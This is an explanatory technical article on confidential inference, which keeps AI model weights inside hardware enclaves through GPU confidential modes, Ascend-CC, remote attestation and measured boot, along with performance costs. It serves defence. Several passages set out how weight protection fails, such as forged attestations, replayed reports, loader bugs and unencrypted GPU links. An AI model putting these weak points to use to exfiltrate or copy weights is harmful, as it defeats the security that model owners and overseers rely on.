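# Keeping AI model weights inside secure hardware and serving only answers

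## What the service protects, and from whom

Confidential inference runs an AI model so that its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are readable only inside an enclave. An enclave is a region of memory and computation that the hardware closes to the rest of the machine, including the operating system and administrators. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of mathematical operations that uses them, together make up the model. If the design works, people outside the enclave can only send requests and read answers. AI companies are interested in the technique because a leading model can cost more than a hundred million dollars to train, and anyone with the right access could copy the resulting file.

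### Why the file is worth stealing

The usual argument for protecting the weights ahead of an AI company's other secrets comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Training a model takes data, research and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights does not have to repeat any of this work. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. With both, the thief can use the model without restriction or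 monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, partly because they take up so much space. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. RAND advises defenders to assume a copy compressed to four bits per weight, since such copies still work decently, but even that would fill 500 gigabytes. The architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can remember it and take it elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, makes the same point about research ideas in general, which are spread over code, documents and conversations, so there is no single object to lock up. The weights are a single object, and most people who work with the model, inside or outside the company, need only its output and not the weights themselves.

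### Why ordinary encryption stops short

A company can encrypt the weights on disk and whenever they cross a network, and RAND asks for both even at its lowest levels of security. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because the processor multiplies and adds their actual values. The server must first decrypt them into memory, where they stay for as long as the company serves the model. On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can therefore copy the weights without breaking any encryption. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines confidential computing as extending protection from data in storage and in transit to data in use, and enclaves are the usual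 way to do this.

Homomorphic encryption is a method of computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is far too slow for large models. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3-8B, a model of eight billion weights. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre accelerator, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100. Generating the answer takes additional time. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for the same model, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than thirteen hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token for models up to that size. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted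 Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole generation loop encrypted on the server, and each token took 544 seconds with GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million weights.

These systems also hide the user's prompt rather than the model's weights. Fan and colleagues built a system in which the server holds the weights unencrypted, and they expressly leave the weights unprotected. Encrypting the weights too would slow the system further, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. For now, a company that serves a large model has to decrypt the weights somewhere.

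### Three parties, and an attacker who controls the machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes three parties to the computation:

- The model owner trained the model, or adapted an existing one on private data.
- The user supplies the input and receives the output.
- The operator runs the machines. It may be a cloud company or an on-site computing service, and it may rent out bare machines or sell a finished AI service.

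One organisation can fill two of these roles. An AI company with its own data centre is both owner and operator, and it then has to worry about its own staff, among others.

The threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) gives the attacker control of everything outside the enclave: the host (the machine and system software around it), the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the other two as attackers. With these assumptions, the designer has less need to guess how the attacker got in. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, compromising suppliers, extorting staff and breaking in with weapons, and warns that strong defence against one category does not protect against the others. Many of these methods give the attacker control of the host, which the design already assumes.

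Whoever controls the host can always switch it off, so an enclave protects the secrecy of the weights but not the availability of the service. It also protects only the running model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a carelessly stored backup can defeat that protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose threat model they adopt, wants attacks through the platform to stop being "economically or logically viable". That standard is much harder to meet when a state is trying to steal a leading AI model.

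### The user's secret and the owner's secret

Such a system can protect two kinds of secret. The user may want to hide prompts and answers from the operator, and the model's owner may want to hide the model from the operator and the operator's customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims that need separate designs, and a system can meet one without the other. For example, a hospital could run a freely downloadable model, whose weights are not secret, in an enclave so that the cloud company never sees patient records. An AI company could install its model in a customer's building with the weights sealed in an enclave, while the customer's administrators read every prompt on its way in.

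Protecting privacy and protecting the weights also require different evidence and audits. For privacy, the user needs evidence about the software before sending any data, and an auditor looks for code that logs or copies prompts. For the weights, the owner needs that evidence before releasing the decryption key, and the auditor looks for any path by which the weights could get out. The argument for serving only answers is about protecting the weights. With that protection, an owner can use someone else's cloud, machines close to the users, or a customer's own hardware without handing over the model. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may wish to block even its own access to the weights, from the start of training.

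One of the two more familiar ways to give people a model is to publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own hardware and modify it, which includes removing its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to prohibit publishing weights. They argue that open models let outsiders find flaws and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The AI platform Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked its reverse engineering. An enclave service keeps the weights private, so it gives up these benefits.

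An ordinary hosted API is an interface through which programs send prompts to a model on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse requests and ban accounts, and users never have access to the weights. An enclave service looks much the same from outside, but an ordinary host holds the decrypted weights in memory that its administrators can read. Moving from a hosted API to an enclave therefore protects the model's owner against people with access to the machines, but gives no extra protection against users who send harmful requests.

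### RAND's five levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND groups attackers by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers each level should stop. The levels are cumulative. RAND states that they are meant to help security teams calibrate, not to serve as a compliance standard.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main demands on the handling of weights |
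|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Best-effort encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them |
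| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Enclaves, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Complete network isolation, or special sealed devices |

RAND first calls for enclaves at SL4, under three conditions. The enclave must withstand physical attack, which the GPU versions of 2024 did not. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is created inside the enclave and stored nowhere else. And the enclave may run only audited, signed code, specified in advance, that does nothing except decrypt the weights, run the model and output its response.

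For SL5, RAND wants hardware that did not exist when it wrote its report. The hardware would be based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box in which banks and internet authorities keep secret keys. The box uses a key on request but never reveals it. An equivalent for AI would hold the weights and allow only running and fine-tuning the model. Its limits would be built into the circuitry so that they do not depend on signature checks alone. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of 2026 has begun to turn it into requirements for AI data centres.

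The experts agreed less as the security levels rose. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was the strategic next step, and nearly as clear agreement that it was not ready for production in mid-2024. These findings reflect expert judgement about a promising technology rather than measurements of how well it resists attack.

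### Loading the model and answering a request

The mechanism needs three cryptographic tools. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly make two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Public-key encryption uses a similar pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it.

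The owner first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage, where a thief would find only ciphertext. The host then starts the loader, a small program inside the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of what it has loaded, and the loader makes a new pair of keys. A signed statement, called the attestation, carries the hash and the new public key to the key service, which holds the key to the weights. If the signature is genuine and the hash is on the approved list, the key service encrypts the weight key with the loader's public key and sends it back through the hostile host, which cannot read it. The loader recovers the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic.

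Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines how a request moves through a system the company was then developing. An API server decrypts the incoming request, turns the text into tokens, encrypts it again and passes it to the inference server. Most of the software on that server is untrusted and handles only ciphertext. It passes the request to the loader, which decrypts it, has the accelerator run the model, and encrypts the answer before releasing it. The loader accepts only programs signed by the company's build system, which certifies that several engineers have reviewed the code. The weights reach the loader encrypted and never leave it.

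This design did not yet cover the full threat model. In 2025, methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its computing providers for the hypervisor and the physical security of the data centre. An attacker who controlled either would have controlled something the design trusted.

### What has to be true

The claim that such a service keeps its weights secret rests on five conditions.

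1. Decrypted weights exist only inside the enclave.
2. The hardware can prove to a distant party what software is running there.
3. The key to the weights goes only to software that has passed this proof.
4. That software never writes the weights out.
5. The answers reveal too little for anyone to rebuild the model from them.

Suppose all five hold and an attacker has taken over the host. The attacker will find only ciphertext on the disk, on the network and in the enclave's memory. They can start a different program in an enclave to dump the weights, but its hash will be wrong, so the key service will not give it the key. They can also run the genuine loader, but it returns only answers, which are not enough to recover the weights.

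The protection fails if any one of these conditions fails, even if the others hold. If someone extracts the hardware's signing key, they can forge an attestation for a program running on an unprotected machine, and a correctly working key service will then send the decryption key to that machine. If an approved loader has a bug that lets a malformed request read its memory, an attacker can extract the weights through the service's normal interface, even though the isolation around the loader is intact.

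The conditions also depend on different people. Chip makers largely provide isolation and attestation, and the owner can test their designs only in part. The key service and the loader are software that the owner can write, review and keep small. No enclave can meet the fifth condition, which depends on the model, how much detail each answer contains and how many answers one attacker can collect. RAND accepts that even the sealed devices it calls for at SL5 would not protect against abuse of the legitimate interface.

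## Closing memory to the rest of the machine

Condition 1 requires that decrypted weights exist only inside the enclave. On a server that runs a large model, this means closing two memories to the rest of the machine. The weights usually pass through the central processor's (CPU's) main memory, then stay in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. Processor makers have sold CPU enclaves for more than a decade, but accelerator enclaves came much later. The first was in NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) whose confidential mode shipped in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 Substack essay by elsiejang1.

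### How a CPU closes its memory

A CPU enclave combines access control with encryption. Inside the chip, the processor works on unencrypted data and checks each memory access, so the host's operating system gets nothing readable if it requests an enclave's page. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on its return. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an MLSys 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes how this works for confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine. Each has its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never holds. The design is meant to leave both an administrator and someone probing the memory modules with ciphertext, though researchers have found ways around some of these protections.

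Disks and network cards normally read and write memory directly, so the hardware has to block them from the enclave's pages. Software inside the enclave therefore encrypts outgoing data and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the enclave and the device can both reach. Today's confidential GPUs use the same arrangement, which causes much of their slowdown.

The products differ in how much they enclose, and therefore in the size of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, encloses part of a single program in an enclave. The operating system stays outside, so when the program needs to read a file, for example, the processor has to leave the enclave, save its state and invalidate its caches. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran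 language models in SGX with Gramine, a thin library that intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and handles some of them inside the enclave. The trusted software is then just the program and the library, but complex AI software is hard to run this way.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, which can run ordinary Linux and AI frameworks. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX. But the trusted computing base includes the guest operating system and all its services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The owner also has to set up protections that Gramine provides automatically, such as disk encryption.

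AWS Nitro Enclaves instead rely on AWS's own hypervisor for isolation. The hypervisor splits a small virtual machine off a customer's larger one and gives it no disk or network connection, only a local channel to the larger machine. This shuts out the customer's own administrators, but a model owner who rents from AWS still has to trust AWS. Nitro Enclaves therefore do not protect against the attacker in the previous section's threat model, who can control the hypervisor.

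| Technology | What it encloses | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The processor, the program and usually a small library in place of the operating system |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The processor and its security firmware, the guest operating system and everything running on it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a larger one | AWS's hypervisor and hardware, and the software in the enclave |

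Only some of the table's options are available for a large model on NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, so the owner always has to trust the guest operating system.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how the mode works. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest on an H100 in an AMD server by adding probes to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and comparing the results with the company's patents.

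Setup begins when the hypervisor hands the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, running inside that machine, sends firmware to the GPU, which checks NVIDIA's signatures before running it. The driver and a control processor on the GPU then open an authenticated session using SPDM, an industry protocol that lets a computer and a device agree on a shared secret. They use this secret to derive separate keys for different channels and directions of data transfer, 44 in all on an H100.

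The GPU also has to shut out the host. A host normally reads and changes a GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. Gu and colleagues read every four-byte field in that window, more than four million of them. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA does not document what the remaining fields do. The firewall that blocks these reads also keeps the host out of a protected region of GPU memory. That region can take up about 90% of the total, according to an earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). Before any work starts, the virtual machine checks a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings and marks the GPU as ready.

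The weights can now move to the GPU. They are decrypted in the virtual machine's closed memory, which the GPU cannot read, so NVIDIA's software encrypts them again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. A copy engine, a unit of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results travel back by the reverse process. Each channel counts its messages, so the host cannot replay an old one. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks that unit from memory outside the region. When the virtual machine releases the GPU, a security processor deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

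The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. The memory chips share a package with the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections. The weights therefore sit unencrypted in GPU memory, behind a firewall. It is less clear whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that its data-centre chips do. But in its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, and not for the B200 used in data centres.

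Debugging tools could also expose data, since they show what a program is doing. NVIDIA therefore turns off kernel profiling in confidential mode, along with the timers that measure short operations on the GPU, because precise timings can reveal something about the data. A developer can start the GPU in a mode that allows debugging, but NVIDIA states that a GPU in this mode fails attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that disabling the timers can make software choose badly when it times several versions of an operation to pick the fastest, because a disabled timer may even return negative values.

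Gu and colleagues traced six paths along which data cross between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found gaps in several. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves their headers readable. A hostile host can see when commands run, and might reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the queue's pointers. The signals that confirm a memory wipe are also unprotected. The researchers report no leak of weights through these gaps, but the weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for GPU computing, where they could only infer what the encryption covers. Asad and Grunseid offer some support for the inference. They moved 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the virtual machine while watching the encryption library, and counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through its decryption function.

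### Models that need many GPUs

A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs eleven B200s for the weights alone. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results over fast direct links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, so those links need protection as well.

On Hopper, the H100's generation, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential virtual machine eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Traffic between CPU and GPU stays encrypted, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, which connects the GPUs, to improve performance. An attacker who could tap the links or switches inside the server might read or alter what passes between the GPUs. NVIDIA also warns that this mode cannot change its encryption keys while running, so an attacker can collect a lot of ciphertext under the same key. The operator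 has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. NVIDIA's notes of August 2025 still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but a 2026 post on its developer site gives the limit as eight, for both the B200 and the newer B300. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two.

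Work that needs more than eight GPUs has to run on multiple servers, and confidential mode slows the transfer of data between them. A GPU in confidential mode cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so the data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. For H100 servers, Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes per second on this route, compared with 40 gigabytes per second without confidential mode.

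NVIDIA addresses this by enlarging the protected area. VentureBeat describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every bus. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls the result a unified security domain and says it runs nearly as fast as it would unencrypted. The company's published Blackwell tests can't confirm or refute the speed claim, because Blackwell's protection covers at most eight GPUs. If the claim holds, even a model with several trillion weights could run entirely inside the protected area.

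### Accelerators without an enclave of their own

There are two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary. An accelerator with native support, such as a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has its own identity key, firewall and encryption engines, and it receives ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer this arrangement in their design paper. For accelerators without native support, they describe a fallback in which the CPU's enclave takes control of the accelerator and mediates access to it.

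AMD's Instinct GPUs can work roughly this way. SEV-TIO, an extension of SEV-SNP, lets a confidential virtual machine authenticate a device and encrypt the link to it. But the GPU itself has no enclave, as elsiejang1 points out, so the weights' security depends on the CPU's enclave and the link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the fallback is not completely secure and may leak information through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing.

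The protocol behind SEV-TIO can also improve a native design. If both sides support it, a confidential GPU could read the virtual machine's closed memory directly, without a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for this in February 2026, but that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers under NVIDIA's driver at the time.

Few accelerators have complete native protection. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 academic and commercial enclave designs for accelerators. Of the 44 accelerators in these designs, 34 had no support for attestation, and only those from Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had the full mechanism. They also found that 30 of the 51 designs were exposed to physical attacks that their designers had underestimated.

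Neither Google's TPUs nor Amazon's Trainium chips had a native enclave in early 2026. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1, who attended. The seventh-generation TPU starts only authenticated firmware and restricts debugging, but its public documentation does not describe hardware memory encryption, and neither does Trainium's. AWS can verify a machine's software before releasing a key to the weights, and its Nitro system isolates customers from one another, but Nitro Enclaves have historically covered only the CPU.

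These gaps matter because the largest AI companies use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever machines protect them least. An owner could keep its most sensitive model on chips with native support, but it would give up part of its computing capacity.

### Ascend-CC: leaving out the CPU

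NVIDIA's native support still requires trusting the CPU's enclave, a virtual machine that holds the session keys and, while loading the model, the decrypted weights. Someone who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU's defences. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) try to remove this dependence in *Ascend-CC*, a research design from Huawei and ETH Zurich. They modified the firmware and supporting software of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, and treated everything on the host as hostile, including the CPU.

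The model's owner and the user each set up a separate key with the accelerator. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs, called operators, that carry out the model's arithmetic. The host copies the encrypted data into the accelerator's memory and tells the accelerator to run. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the user's data and the working space. If this fails, the run stops. After the run, the accelerator encrypts the output with the user's key and reopens only the memory that the host needs for the next exchange.

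Closing the memory is not enough, because the host also writes the accelerator's list of tasks. A hostile host could add an instruction that copies part of the weights into the output. To prevent this, the owner computes a keyed checksum over the operators in their correct order. The host decides where in memory each operator goes and sends those addresses to the user, who returns checksums covering the addresses and the owner's sequence. Once the memory is closed, the accelerator recomputes the checksums from the tasks it received and decrypts the weights only if they all match.

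Dhar and colleagues measured slowdowns generally below 0.1% on Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights. GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights, slowed by 16% on inputs of 50 tokens and by 0.91% on inputs of about two thousand tokens. All these tests ran one request at a time on a single accelerator, which cannot hold a model of 70 billion weights. The security analysis is informal and leaves out side channels.

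The design reduces what the owner has to trust, but it also replaces reliance on Intel or AMD with reliance on Huawei's firmware, which includes a small Linux system, a memory manager and a task scheduler. It treats the cloud provider as hostile, yet assumes that the provider runs the certificate system through which owners and users recognise a genuine chip. Ascend-CC makes a good case that the owner doesn't have to trust the CPU, but it does not show that this works for a model spread over many accelerators.

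### What the protection costs in speed

Chrapek and colleagues compared CPU and GPU enclaves in 2025. They ran Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on a server with Intel Xeon processors, using 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output. On one processor, throughput was 4.8 to 6.2% lower in SGX and 5.5 to 10.7% lower in TDX than on the same server without an enclave. Part of TDX's loss came from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine already reduced throughput by 1.8 to 5.4%. Overheads were larger when the model was spread over two processors, at 12 to 24% in TDX and up to 230% in SGX, whose drivers placed data badly between the two processors' memories.

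The study's GPU tests ran the same model with and without confidential mode on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Confidential mode reduced performance by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as requests grew longer or more numerous. The GPU was much faster than the CPUs, but for small workloads a CPU enclave could produce tokens for as little as half the price. Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding for the study.

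NVIDIA's own 2026 figures are for the B300 running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens each, throughput fell by 2.0% when four requests ran at once and by 7.5% with 128. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the loss stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to the best of these results but not typical for the shorter inputs. NVIDIA's baseline was also a virtual machine, so its figures exclude the slowdown from virtualisation that Chrapek and colleagues included in their TDX figures.

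Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a wider range of conditions on a server with eight B200s. They changed only the confidential-computing settings between paired runs.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, serving software as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, patched software | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
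| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, in 16-bit arithmetic | 10 to 13% |

The large loss in the first row comes from the serving software. After each step, it copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the program must wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. The patch moves the waiting to a separate thread. The two single-GPU rows use different models, so they are not exactly comparable, but the patch also restored nearly normal speed on the model in the first row.

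Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found the same bottleneck on the B300. Matrix multiplication, which is most of a model's work, ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but the complete service lost 13 to 27% of its throughput. They recovered up to 92% of the lost performance by moving the copying to worker threads. Both work for Phala, a vendor of confidential computing, so most of the Blackwell evidence comes from companies with an interest in the technique. Still, the two smaller companies publish losses several times larger than NVIDIA's for software without the fix, and all three trace the loss to traffic between CPU and GPU.

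The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to remove, because it applies to every byte that the GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth on these links. Training and reading long prompts use the links heavily, while generating an answer one token at a time leaves them mostly idle. Reading the prompt is a larger share of the work for a 256-token answer than for a 2,048-token one, so encryption slows the shorter answer proportionally more. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the throughput.

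### Why many small transfers cost more than long computations

Confidential mode adds a charge each time the CPU and GPU deal with each other, and almost none while the GPU computes. A model's forward pass consists of many separate GPU operations, and the CPU normally has to launch each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. The extra 12 microseconds are the same whether the operation lasts ten microseconds or ten milliseconds. This gives a rule of thumb:

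extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In a test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, each step generated one token for each of eight requests and needed about 185 launches. The rule predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. With more requests in each step, the GPU computes for longer but the number of launches hardly changes, so the added time is a smaller share of the step. The authors project an overhead of about 15% at the batch sizes of a production service.

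The remedy is to launch less often. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command. In a simplified model of token generation with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the same work was recorded as one graph, confidential mode made it only 1.04 times as long. The rule of thumb fits this test less well, predicting an extra 2.2 milliseconds without the graph when the measured increase was 3.7, but reducing launches still clearly reduced the slowdown.

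Copying data follows a similar pattern. Preparing the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds regardless of the amount of data, and encrypting large blocks then takes about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. For the few bytes that identify a new token, preparation takes nearly all the time. Phala found that opening more parallel streams does not speed up copying, because transfers within one program still run one after another. Asad and Grunseid saw the speed fall from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second when sixteen threads, rather than one, sent data to a GPU.

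Loading the weights is one very large copy, so it avoids most of the fixed overhead but incurs the full overhead per byte. In one test, copying to the GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those rates, filling a B200's memory takes 52 seconds instead of under four. The delay matters little for a service that loads its model once and runs for days.

The delay becomes serious when the model does not fit in GPU memory and the server has to keep moving data in and out. *OPT-66B*, with 66 billion weights, needs about 132 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that serving it in confidential mode cut throughput by 88.2% in tests. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that servers that switched between models had 45 to 70% higher throughput with confidential mode off. An operator who wants closed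 memory without a large slowdown therefore needs enough GPUs to keep the whole model loaded.

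## Proving what software is running

Closed memory protects the weights only if the right program is inside it, and the host decides which program to start. Condition 2 therefore requires the hardware to prove to a remote owner which software it has loaded.

### Who proves what to whom

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the terms that engineers use for proofs of what software is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023, but the document describes an architecture and is not a standard.

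- The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, here the enclave and the hardware under it.
- Evidence is what the attester reports about itself. It includes the measurement, which is a hash of the loaded software and settings, and often the firmware version and whether debugging is on.
- Reference values are the measurements that approved software should produce.
- An endorsement is a statement, usually from the chip maker, that the hardware measures and signs reliably.
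- The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a key.

In the RFC's terms, an attestation is signed evidence. In one of the RFC's examples, a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted model, and its server sends the key only to devices that pass the check. In an enclave service, the key service is the relying party. It can verify the evidence itself or accept results from someone else's verifier, which the model's owner must then also trust.

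### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the application. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register in the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

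H is a cryptographic hash function. For a toy example with three-digit numbers, let H be the last three digits of (7 × the old value + the stage's hash). Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the bootloader, changing its hash from 583 to 127.

| Stage | Register, approved software | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (hash 214) | 214 | 214 |
| Bootloader (hash 583, or 127 if altered) | 81 | 625 |
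| Kernel (hash 396) | 963 | 771 |

The firmware and kernel are the same in both columns, but the final values differ. The altered bootloader now controls the machine and can extend the register further, but it cannot remove its own hash. With the toy formula, the attacker could still get back to 963 by choosing a kernel whose hash is 588, but nobody can feasibly find such a kernel when the register uses a real function such as SHA-384.

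The lowest stage has no earlier stage to measure it, so manufacturers put it in read-only memory or in the chip's own circuits, and the verifier has to rely on their endorsement. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

The final value alone does not show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of every hash it added. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) used this method for a small language service on a rented cloud machine. The service ran a public model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. They packed the application and its libraries into one read-only image that the bootloader hashes, and read the bootloader's source code to confirm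 that it starts the same bytes it has hashed.

### The exchange, step by step

The signed register has to reach the owner without anyone being able to fake, reuse or redirect it. In Li and colleagues' system, the exchange works as follows.

1. The owner opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, and sends a challenge of 32 random bytes.
2. The software in the enclave holds the private key for this connection. It hashes the challenge together with the matching public key and details of the session.
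3. The processor places this hash in a report beside the boot measurements and signs the report.
4. The owner checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker.
5. The owner compares the measurements with the reference values. It then recomputes the hash from step 2, using its own challenge and the public key that the connection is actually using.

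The hash in step 2 is

d = SHA-512(protocol, challenge, TLS public key, session, role, workload name, hash of the boot log)

The role distinguishes the adapter's owner from an ordinary client, so neither can use a report made for the other. The owner sends the decryption key only if the signature is genuine, the platform is acceptable, the application is approved, and d matches.

The challenge, a random value from the client, prevents an attacker from reusing an old attestation report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that lacked one. Before Meta launched AI processing of WhatsApp messages, the security company Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that would do it. Someone who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old report to every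 client. Meta now includes a random value from the client's side of the connection in each report. A timestamp would be an alternative, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves have no trustworthy clock.

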